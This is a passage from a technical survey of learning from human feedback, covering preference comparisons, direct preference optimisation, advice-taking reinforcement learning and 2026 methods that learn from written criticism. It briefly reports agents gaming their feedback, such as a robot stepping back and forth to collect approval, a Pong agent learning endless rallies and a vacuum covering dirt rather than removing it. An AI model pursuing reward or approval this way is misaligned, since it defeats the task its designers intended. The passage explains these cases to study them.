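After each answer, training raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's in proportion to how unexpected the answer was. "A over B" has a probability of 0.73, so it still changes the utilities a little, while "C over D" changes almost nothing. If the teacher chooses A in 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the changes from the two answers cancel out when A's utility is 1 higher than B's. As with grades, the size of the difference depends on how inconsistent the teacher is, and if the teacher always chooses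 A, the difference can grow without limit.

Careless mistakes strongly affect the model. If the teacher presses the wrong key and ranks the accident above the return to the depot, the loss is 20, as much as the combined loss from 64 correct answers of "A over B".

Wirth and colleagues list seven ways to score the fit between utilities and answers, including the logistic curve. Several older methods use a hinge loss, which is zero when the preferred option's utility is at least 1 higher than the other's and rises linearly as that lead shrinks below 1. In the example, the hinge loss would be zero for "A over B" and 21 for a mistaken answer on C and D.

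### Which step earned the preference?

So far each run has a single utility, but the agent has to choose individual actions. A numeric reward makes this fairly easy, because the return from any step is that step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step. The agent can therefore split a run at any point and score each part.

Wirth and Fürnkranz explain that a preference between two sequences doesn't carry over to their parts, because nobody knows how the missing steps affected the judgement. For example, suppose run B was ahead of run A halfway across town and then lost time at a closed bridge. The teacher prefers A, although the first half of B was better than the first half of A.

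The usual solution is to assume that the utility of a run is the sum of a utility for each step:

U(τ) = u(s₀, a₀) + u(s₁, a₁) + u(s₂, a₂) + …

The agent then looks for step utilities whose sums match the teacher's answers. Suppose run A took 10 minutes and the other three took 15 minutes each. A and B differ only in length, and their utilities differ by 1, so each extra minute lowers utility by 0.2. B and C are equally long, but only B ended in a delivery, so a delivery adds 2. C and D differ only in the collision, which therefore lowers utility by 20. These three values reproduce every difference between the four runs, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use them as rewards for single steps.

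In practice, a neural network takes in the states and actions and has to work out from many comparisons what matters, because nobody tells the agent to count minutes, deliveries and collisions. The teacher would choose C over D almost every time, so the agent could learn from the answers that a collision is very bad, but not that it lowers the reward by 20.

The sum works only if the value of a step depends on the current state and action, not on what came before. A teacher who forgives one near miss but not a second breaks this rule, unless the state includes a count of near misses. Wirth and colleagues note that the rule also fails when the teacher has information that the policy lacks. If the teacher knows that one street passes a school and the robot's sensors can't detect this, two steps that look identical to the robot will have different values.

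People may also weigh the steps unevenly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a tendency to give too much weight to the beginning and end of an experience, which could affect judgements of video clips. A network trained on the assumption that people weigh every step equally would then assign extra value to the first and last steps because of their position.

Some methods score the whole run from a short list of features, rather than summing over its steps, and search for a policy with a high score. However, they get no reward for individual steps. Another approach assumes that every step contributed equally to the result, so every street the robot drove down that day would count equally towards its collision. Wirth and colleagues report that this assumption reduces the number of preferences needed but is false in many tasks.

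### Learning from two-second clips

Until 2017, it was unclear whether learning from comparisons would work with large neural networks, which often need thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could, with people giving feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted and learned from the rewards that a reward model predicted. In the second, the system cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs. In the third, the reward model learned from the person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the summed rewards of each clip. The person could choose either clip, call them equal or say that they couldn't tell, in which case the system dropped the pair.

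The team made several changes to the basic method. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they can make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, an answer that ranks the robot's accident above its return to the depot has a loss of about 3 instead of 20.

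The clips usually started from different states. Wirth and colleagues considered this a serious difficulty, because the teacher may prefer a clip for its starting situation and not for what the agent did in it. Christiano and colleagues told the contractors who gave the feedback to ignore how the agent had got into that situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

They tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure results. A contractor took three to five seconds to answer a typical question, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

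On the robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 human answers nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The team also simulated a teacher who always chose the clip with the higher true reward. An agent trained on 1,400 of this teacher's answers did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

The games were harder. With 5,500 human answers, the agent improved substantially on most of them, but on Q*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. That second agent rarely overtook a car by trial and error, so it rarely received any reward. The contractors, however, also favoured clips that only showed progress towards overtaking.

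These tests show that comparisons can convey a goal, but the contractors' instructions described that goal closely, so it was not really their own. For a one-legged robot, for example, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The results with human answers also come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks.

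The team's other demonstration had no built-in reward to copy. The researchers, again acting as the teachers, taught the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of work. Comparisons are most useful for this kind of task, because it is easy to recognise a backflip but hard to write a formula for one.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When they collected all the answers at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent optimized for that part. Asking about the most disputed pairs mattered less, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

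They also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the games, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. So even a teacher who could give exact rewards might do better to give comparisons. The team also reported, without publishing measurements, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, which supports Wirth's claim about effort.

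### Language models and direct preference optimisation

Developers adapted this method to chatbots. The prompt replaces the starting state, and an annotator compares two complete answers instead of two clips. Developers first train the chatbot on good examples, then fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.

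The last stage includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, the reference model. Without it, the chatbot could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the predicted reward, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

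Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result, that the best policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

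r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the model being trained and the reference model:

Loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where y₁ is the answer the annotator preferred and y₂ the other one. Developers can minimise it on a fixed collection of comparisons, much as they would train a classifier.

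At the start, the model equals the reference model and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the implied chance of choosing the preferred answer rises only to 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. To raise that chance to 0.73, as in the example of the robot's runs A and B, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's would have to grow about 22,000-fold from its starting value, compared with 2.7-fold if β were 1. A small β therefore lets the comparisons move the model a long way from where it started.

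This method follows the first route, training the policy directly on the comparisons, but it keeps the assumptions of the third. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss can represent any reward function the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The implied reward also remains a sum over steps, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words or word fragments.

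The team compared the method with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then commonly used for this purpose. GPT-4 rated the new method's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly chose the new method's 58 per cent of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker, because the team couldn't find a PPO-trained model that beat the same model without PPO training and had to use a substitute. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

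Textbook treatments now present the method alongside the older one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends it because training a reliable reward model is difficult, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and more stable training. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a separate reward model in isolation and use it to learn from behaviour that nobody has labelled. A reward model can also score new answers as the chatbot changes, which a fixed set of comparisons can't do. The endless rallies in Pong show what can go wrong when the feedback stops early.

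Developers can combine the two approaches by using a reward model to pick the pairs of fresh answers that the chatbot learns from, as in the WildReward experiments.

Researchers who train agents to act in physical or simulated environments have also reconsidered what to learn from comparisons. In the standard method, the teacher judges short segments of behavior, but the agent relies on a score for each step. *PAWS* (2026) addresses this mismatch. It still learns scores for single steps from comparisons of segments, but then adds them up and updates the policy on whole segments. *SP3O* (2026) drops the reward model and instead uses the teacher's preferences to estimate the difference in return between two segments, then adjusts the policy from that estimate.

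## How does an agent learn from advice about what to do?

Advice addresses single decisions, so it leaves the agent less to infer than a comparison of two finished runs does.

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can give without carrying out the task, which sets it apart from demonstrations. Their survey sorts advice by when the teacher gives it and what it refers to. For the delivery robot, the main forms would look like this:

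| Form | When the teacher gives it | Example | Judges or instructs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Usually before training | "If the street is crowded, go slowly." | Instructs |
| Recommended action | Before the robot acts | "Take the wide street here." | Instructs |
| Correction | After the robot acts | "You should have taken the wide street." | Both |
| Approval or disapproval | After the robot acts | "Wrong." | Judges |

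The survey puts comparisons of trajectories in the same family as approval, since both evaluate what the agent has already done.

Instructions save the agent more trial and error than approval and disapproval do. If a robot can choose between 17 actions and the teacher calls one wrong, 16 remain to try, whereas a correction identifies the right one. But approval and disapproval need only two buttons, while corrections need a signal for every action. A general rule covers many situations, but the teacher must foresee them and describe them in terms of what the agent can sense. A recommended action is easier to give, but the agent must work out where else it applies.

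### Rules built into the learner

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch an agent and occasionally write a short program for it. The agent used Q-learning with a neural network to estimate action values, and the system inserted the program directly into this network.

The two researchers had introduced the design in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994), where the agent played a simple video game. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on that paper, gives a sample rule: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. The system handles it in four steps:

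1. A compiler translates terms such as "near" into the agent's sensor readings.
2. The system adds a unit to the network that switches on when the enemy and the obstacle are in those positions. This unit favours moving east.
3. It adds a second unit that switches on if the first was on one step earlier and the agent has just moved east. This one favours moving north.
4. Training on the numeric reward continues and adjusts the new connections.

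Agents trained for 1,000 games, received one of four sets of advice, and then trained for another 2,000 games. Their average total reward ranged from 1.72 to 2.01 depending on the advice, compared with 1.32 after 3,000 games without advice. Advice about eliminating enemies raised the average number of enemies captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice about being surrounded lengthened survival from 32.7 to 46.2 actions. The final reward was similar whether the observer gave the advice at the start or after 1,000 or 2,000 games.

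A rule also needs a strength, so the adviser must again choose numbers. In one method for simulated soccer, the adviser had to write rules such as "if the goal is within 15 metres and the angle between its centre and the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees, the value of shooting is at least 1". Few people could say whether 1 is a high value. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, let the adviser say instead that shooting is preferable to passing in those situations. The adviser compares the two actions once for a whole class of states.

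The system turns the rule into an inequality, Q(shoot) − Q(pass) ≥ β, where Q is the estimated value of an action and β is a margin that the designer still has to choose. It then looks for the estimates that minimise

complexity of the model + C × misfit to experience + μ × shortfall from the advice

where C and μ set how much each kind of error costs. Suppose β is 1, but the agent's experience suggests that passing is worth 0.5 more than shooting. Keeping to experience leaves a shortfall of 1.5 from the advice, and keeping to the advice creates a misfit with experience, so the system settles on whichever compromise costs least. Maclin and colleagues also shrank μ as training went on, multiplying it by e^(−n/2500) after n games. After 2,500 games the advice had 37 per cent of its original weight, and after 25,000 games it had less than 0.01 per cent.

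One experiment compared preference rules, value rules and no advice for two attackers trying to score against a goalkeeper. After 25,000 games, attackers with preference rules earned significantly more reward than those with value rules or no advice. This supports Wirth's view that people give better feedback when they don't need a scale, but only weakly, because the two sets of rules were similar but not identical. The value rules covered all six actions, including when not to move left or right, while the preference rules covered only when to shoot and when to pass.

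### Approval as evidence about the best action

The simplest way to use approval is to count "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1 and add these to the reward. But the agent may then pursue approval instead of the task. If the robot gets +1 for every step towards the door, it can keep stepping back and forward again to collect more. One remedy is to give each state a score Φ and set the extra reward to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so that stepping back loses roughly the reward gained by stepping forward. A teacher's occasional approvals don't have this form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) shows that extra rewards which depend on the action can also leave the task's best policy unchanged, given an assumption about which policies the learning algorithm can settle on. The proof is about extra rewards in general and doesn't specifically address a teacher's approvals.

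In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed not turning approval into a reward at all. Their method, called Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action was the best one in that state. It assumes that a label is correct with probability C, the teacher's reliability. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

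P(action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no labels, this gives a probability of 0.5 that the action is best. With C = 0.8, each net approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so one net approval raises the probability to 0.8 and two raise it to 0.94. With C = 0.5, the teacher is right only half the time, so the labels have no effect.

If only one action can be best, approval of one action also counts against the others. The probability of choosing action a according to the teacher's labels, π_F(a), is then proportional to

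C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent also has a policy of its own, π_R, based on the numeric reward. Griffith and colleagues used a form of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action. Sampling from these ranges many times and counting how often each action comes out on top gives the probability that it is best. The agent multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

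π(a) = π_R(a) × π_F(a) / (sum of the same product over all actions)

Suppose the delivery robot is at the crossroads, C is 0.8, and its own experience so far favours the narrow street.

| Action | "Right" | "Wrong" | Δ | π_F | π_R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow street | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Wide street | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Turn back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

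The formula gives 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for the wide street, 0.05 for the narrow street and 0.2 for turning back, so the wide street's share is 3.2/3.45, or 0.93. Seven labels are enough to reverse the robot's choice. But if further experience made the robot 99.9 per cent sure of the narrow street, it would take that street about 97 per cent of the time, even with the same labels.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They compared it with adding approval to the reward and with two methods that turned approval into a number but used it only when choosing an action. On their scale, 0 means doing no better than an agent without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher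 labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise scored higher on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). The agents that added approval to their reward sometimes got stuck in loops, such as moving back and forth between two squares in Pac-Man until a ghost came near.

The competing methods also needed settings for how strongly approval should count and how fast its influence should fade, and the right values depended on the size of the game. In a larger version of Frogger, with the settings unchanged, these methods did about as well as an agent without a teacher, while Advise still learned faster. Advise's only setting is the teacher's reliability, which doesn't depend on the game.

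In this form, a label affects only the state in which the teacher gave it. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network on the labels so that the agent can apply them to states it has never visited. Advice can also be given in words, and one sentence can apply to many states. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) builds on the same product of two policies, and *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) replaces the labels with natural-language advice, partly for this reason. A language model could replace the human adviser, as long as someone could estimate how often its recommendations are right.

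### When should a teacher with few interventions speak?

People have limited patience for watching an agent learn, so Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, asked how best to use a fixed number of recommendations. Their teacher was an agent that had already learned the task, and their student was one just starting to learn it. When the teacher recommended an action, the student took it and learned from the reward that followed, as it would after any exploratory action.

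They compared four strategies:

- **Early advising:** the teacher advises in every state until the budget runs out.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher advises only where the choice matters, which means that the gap between the values of the best and worst actions exceeds a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces its next action, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
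- **Predictive advising:** the teacher does the same, but guesses the student's next action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state s is I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) over the available actions. At a crossroads where one street leads to an on-time delivery, worth 3, and the other to an accident, worth −20, the importance is 23. Where the choice is only between arriving on time and arriving late, it is 1. The recommendation contains no number, but the teacher needs cardinal information to decide when to give it, because a teacher who knew only which street was better at each crossroads wouldn't know how much the choice mattered.

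In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, each student trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give 1,000 recommendations in total, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. They built some students that could learn only a simple policy, scoring about 2,600 points a game, and others that could learn a better one, scoring about 3,800. When teacher and student were of the same type, early advising greatly helped the simpler students but made no significant difference to the more capable ones. Importance advising did slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting did best. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the simpler students, although its predictions were right only 79 per cent of the time.

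The best timing also depended on the student. Teachers of the simpler students did best by giving most of their advice in the first ten games. When both teacher and student were capable, the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its advice over 100 games. In the easier task with the underpowered car, the teacher guessed the student's actions correctly only about half the time, and predictive advising lost its lead over importance advising.

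Later work treats the timing of advice as something to learn. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) defines teaching as a decision task in which the teacher's state includes the remaining advice budget. The student can also decide when to ask, and *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) uses the novelty of the advice to guide that decision. A beginner may judge its own needs badly, so Wei, Liu and colleagues use a separate model to measure how similar situations are and decide from that when the agent should ask. In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they report much faster learning than with earlier methods. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes work that makes the budget last longer by reusing advice the student has already received.

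The simple strategy of early advising has worked better with deep neural networks than Torrey and Taylor's results might suggest. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it does very well when the advice budget is small, because good examples at the start make the network's estimates more stable.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

In each of these mechanisms, the agent's own experience can outweigh the teacher's advice. Training can weaken the connections that a bad rule added to the network, and the fading penalty in the soccer system eventually removes almost all of a rule's influence. A bad recommendation from a budgeted teacher leads the student to make one poor move, and the student then learns from the resulting reward. In policy shaping, the assumed reliability limits how much each label counts.

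The evidence that Advise can tolerate a teacher's mistakes is strongest when the mistakes are random. Griffith and colleagues tested it with one teacher who was right only 55 per cent of the time and another who labelled only one action in ten. Advise never did noticeably worse than learning without a teacher. Its lowest score was −0.01, compared with −2.87 for one of the other methods. They also gave the agent the wrong accuracy figure for a teacher who was right 80 per cent of the time. The agent made almost no use of the labels when it assumed 55 per cent, and learned even faster in these two games when it assumed 100 per cent. However, Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the teacher's accuracy can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

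The formula is much less reliable when the teacher is consistently wrong. It assumes that the teacher knows the best action and makes mistakes independently. Suppose the teacher wrongly believes that the narrow street is safe and approves of it ten times. With C = 0.8, the odds in its favour become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, although all ten labels reflect a single mistaken belief. A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time a situation recurs would cause the same problem.

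Torrey and Taylor came closer to testing consistent errors, because their teachers followed fixed policies and some were weaker than their students could become. Teachers that averaged about 2,600 points helped students capable of 3,800 when they corrected or predicted the students' mistakes, and the students eventually outperformed them. No teacher did any harm, but even the weak ones were competent, since random play earns only about 250 points. The result therefore doesn't show how a misleading teacher would affect a student.

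The soccer experiment used only sensible rules, and all four sets of advice in the video game helped, so neither experiment shows how quickly an agent recovers from a bad rule.

Some designers make the teacher harder to overrule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019), the teacher pushes a continuous action, such as a steering angle, in one direction or the other. The method guarantees that every correction has a significant effect, even if the agent is confident in its own policy. This keeps the agent from ignoring good corrections but leaves it less protected against bad ones. The teacher is supposed to stop once the agent performs well enough, and ordinary reinforcement learning then takes over.

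### Advice with and without a reward

In nearly all of these systems, advice helps the agent find good behaviour sooner, but the numeric reward still determines which behaviour counts as good. This arrangement works well because advice usually covers only some situations and may be wrong in others. It is also why Torrey and Taylor's students could surpass their teachers.

But learning from reward can override good advice as well as bad. If someone advises the robot vacuum cleaner to suck up the dirt but covering it earns reward faster, the robot will gradually learn to cover it instead. Advice that only speeds up learning therefore can't fix a badly chosen reward.

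When an agent has only advice to learn from, the advice must also define the goal. Najar and Chetouani describe TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone that learns to predict how strongly the teacher would approve of each action in each state. The agent can then take the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone found that this works best with a discount factor of zero, which means the agent ignores all future approval. A teacher who approves of turning into the wide street has already considered where it leads, so adding later approvals would count the same consequences again. The teacher's foresight largely removes the credit assignment problem, as it does with comparisons of single actions.

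An agent can also learn from corrections alone, without a reward, as in a method by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar that the survey cites. In theory, labels of right and wrong are also enough. Griffith and colleagues argue that an agent would eventually find the best policy even if a teacher labelled only a small share of its actions, provided the labels were better than chance. But the larger version of Frogger had 33,360 states, and a teacher would need to label each of them several times unless the agent could generalise from one state to another.

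Without a reward, the agent cannot discover on its own that its teacher is consistently wrong. It can learn to avoid the teacher's occasional mistakes, because they average out over many labels, but it cannot improve on the teacher's beliefs about which action is best.

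## Can written criticism take the place of a score?

The early advice-taking systems needed a compiler to turn a written rule into something the agent could use. A language model can use criticism such as "your loop stops one item too early" directly, and its next answer is often better. But the improvement lasts only while the criticism is in the prompt. In 2026 several research groups looked for ways to make the improvement permanent.

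Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, explain why written criticism might be worth using. Reinforcement learning for language models usually gets about one bit of information from each attempt, such as a pass/fail result or a preference label. A demonstration contains far more, but good ones are expensive, and the most capable models have no stronger model to copy. Criticism contains more information than a label and less than a demonstration. It can identify the faulty step, the broken rule or a possible fix, and users, compilers and automated graders already produce plenty of it.

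The usual baseline in this research is GRPO, a method for learning from pass-or-fail rewards. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and, in its simplest form, gives each attempt an *advantage* equal to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token (a word or word fragment) in an attempt gets the same value, whether or not it contributed to the result. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

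### Learning from the second attempt

The simplest way to use criticism is to put it in the prompt, let the model try again, and reward both attempts. Song and colleagues found that this mostly improves the second attempt. Users want a good answer the first time, so the team developed a method called self-distillation, which works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question x with y₀.
2. A critic writes a criticism c of that answer.
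3. The model reads the question, its answer and the criticism, and writes a new answer y₁.
4. Training changes the probability that the model gives y₁ when it sees only the question.

The size and direction of the change depend on the advantage

A = R(y₁) − average of R(y₀) over the group

where R is the ordinary reward. The update follows the average of A × ∇ ln π(y₁ | x), where ∇ ln π(y₁ | x) is the change in the model's parameters that makes y₁ more likely.

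Comparing the second attempts with the first matters most when the criticism works well. Suppose two of eight first attempts pass and all eight second attempts do. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 over the first attempts, but every advantage would be zero if training compared the second attempts with each other.

In theory, training should also reweight each new answer by how likely the model was to give it without the criticism. That weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it varies widely for long answers. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving it out and accepting some bias.

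### Learning to predict the criticism

In their second method, feedback modelling, the model also learns to write the criticism itself. Training maximises

total reward over both attempts − λ × average of −ln π(c | x, y)

where the last term measures how badly the model predicts the criticism c of answer y, and λ sets how much that counts. A group of eight failures now teaches the model something, because each failure comes with a text to predict.

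Song and colleagues support this with a proof about early training in a simplified model. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, a learner trained only on the reward needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate any one component of the update reliably. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it needs thousands of attempts. Predicting criticism can move the model in directions that the rare successes barely reveal, although the proof doesn't show that moving in those directions raises the reward.

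The learner in the experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows how well the learner did on first attempts, without any criticism. The first five rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are scores from 1 to 10 that a language model gave to pieces of writing.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with criticism in the prompt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
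|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains persist without feedback, but they are much larger on the puzzles than in mathematics, and the puzzles' test problems closely resemble the training problems. The AIME results come from only 30 questions, so the differences there mean little. On Binary Matrix, putting the criticism in the prompt worked nearly as well as the new methods.

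To check that the text itself mattered, the team replaced each criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse. Feedback modelling also let the model criticise and revise its own answers at test time. This raised accuracy further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Re-scoring the first attempt token by token

Self-distillation in this form still assigns a single advantage to the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the feedback to assign credit within the first attempt. In its method, SDPO, the model answers the question, receives feedback such as an error message, and then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer had it seen the feedback first. It doesn't have to write a second answer. The model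 with the feedback acts as a teacher for the same model without it.

The advantage of the token yₜ is

Aₜ = ln [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

where f is the feedback. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.3. Its advantage is then ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, while most of the other tokens stay near zero. The model can also learn what it should have written. If the probability of closing the bracket straight after n rises from 0.05 to 0.6, that alternative has an advantage of about 2.5.

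The full loss adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at every position:

Loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens), π(· | x, f, earlier tokens))

KL is the same measure of distance used in the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its reference model. Training treats the second set of probabilities as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

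Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. They used half of each problem's tests during training and the full set to score first attempts at the same problems. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO and 27.9 before training, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when the team averaged the token advantages into one value per answer, so the gain came partly from the extra information and partly from finer credit assignment.

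The team also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was pass or fail. SDPO paired a failed attempt with one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question. Across two models and five tasks, SDPO averaged about 70 per cent after five hours of training and GRPO about 67, although GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons. These results support token-level credit assignment but don't test the effect of written criticism.

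The advantage of written feedback over a score is easiest to see on problems that a model almost never solves. On nine very hard programming problems, GRPO would have had nothing to learn from until its first success, but SDPO could learn from the error messages. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for sampling repeatedly from the untrained model and 35.6 per cent for keeping the feedback in a long conversation.

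In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench comparison and got similar results, with 46.7 per cent for SDPO and 40.5 per cent for GRPO. They also found SDPO unstable on some science tasks, where its accuracy fluctuated or collapsed late in training.

### Who supplied the knowledge?

Song and colleagues' critic was far more capable than their learner, and some of its criticisms contained the answer, which makes them close to demonstrations. In one published example, the learner said a grid maze was impossible, and the critic listed every cell on a route to the exit. In another, the critic corrected an addition, and the corrected sum was the answer to the problem. The critic revealed less in a logic puzzle, where it pointed out a circular assumption and suggested what to test, and the learner's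 second answer was right.

The gains may therefore come partly from the larger model's ability to solve the problems. A baseline that learned from that model's own solutions would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the main comparison did not include one.

SDPO is stronger evidence on this point, because its feedback came from running the code and from the model's own successes. But the model has to be able to use the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO never trains the teacher to interpret feedback and relies on whatever ability the teacher already has. That fits the results by model size. SDPO beat GRPO by only a small margin with the smallest Qwen3 models, and did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

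Neither team tested criticism from people. Song and colleagues mention users' complaints as an abundant source of feedback, but warn that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and would probably need filtering. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) cites other 2026 work that learns from users' feedback, but its own critic is also a language model.

### Why a criticism can teach more than a solution

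Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that showing the teacher a complete correct solution can seriously harm performance in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and with SDPO, using correct solutions as SDPO's feedback. GRPO raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO lowered it by about 40 per cent.

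Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of expressed doubt. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times in an average answer without help, but about nine times when it was given the full solution. Training then teaches the model to write just as confidently when it has no solution, so it has fewer chances to notice a mistake. The drop was smaller when the team removed the reasoning from the solutions and left only the short final write-up.

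Criticism of the model's own steps may avoid some of this. Kara and Ersoy trained a small model on hard mathematics problems, and its average accuracy was 35.8 per cent with step-by-step criticism, 30.6 with a reference solution and 19.7 with GRPO's pass-or-fail reward. The size of the differences is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and they reported the best result from any point in training.

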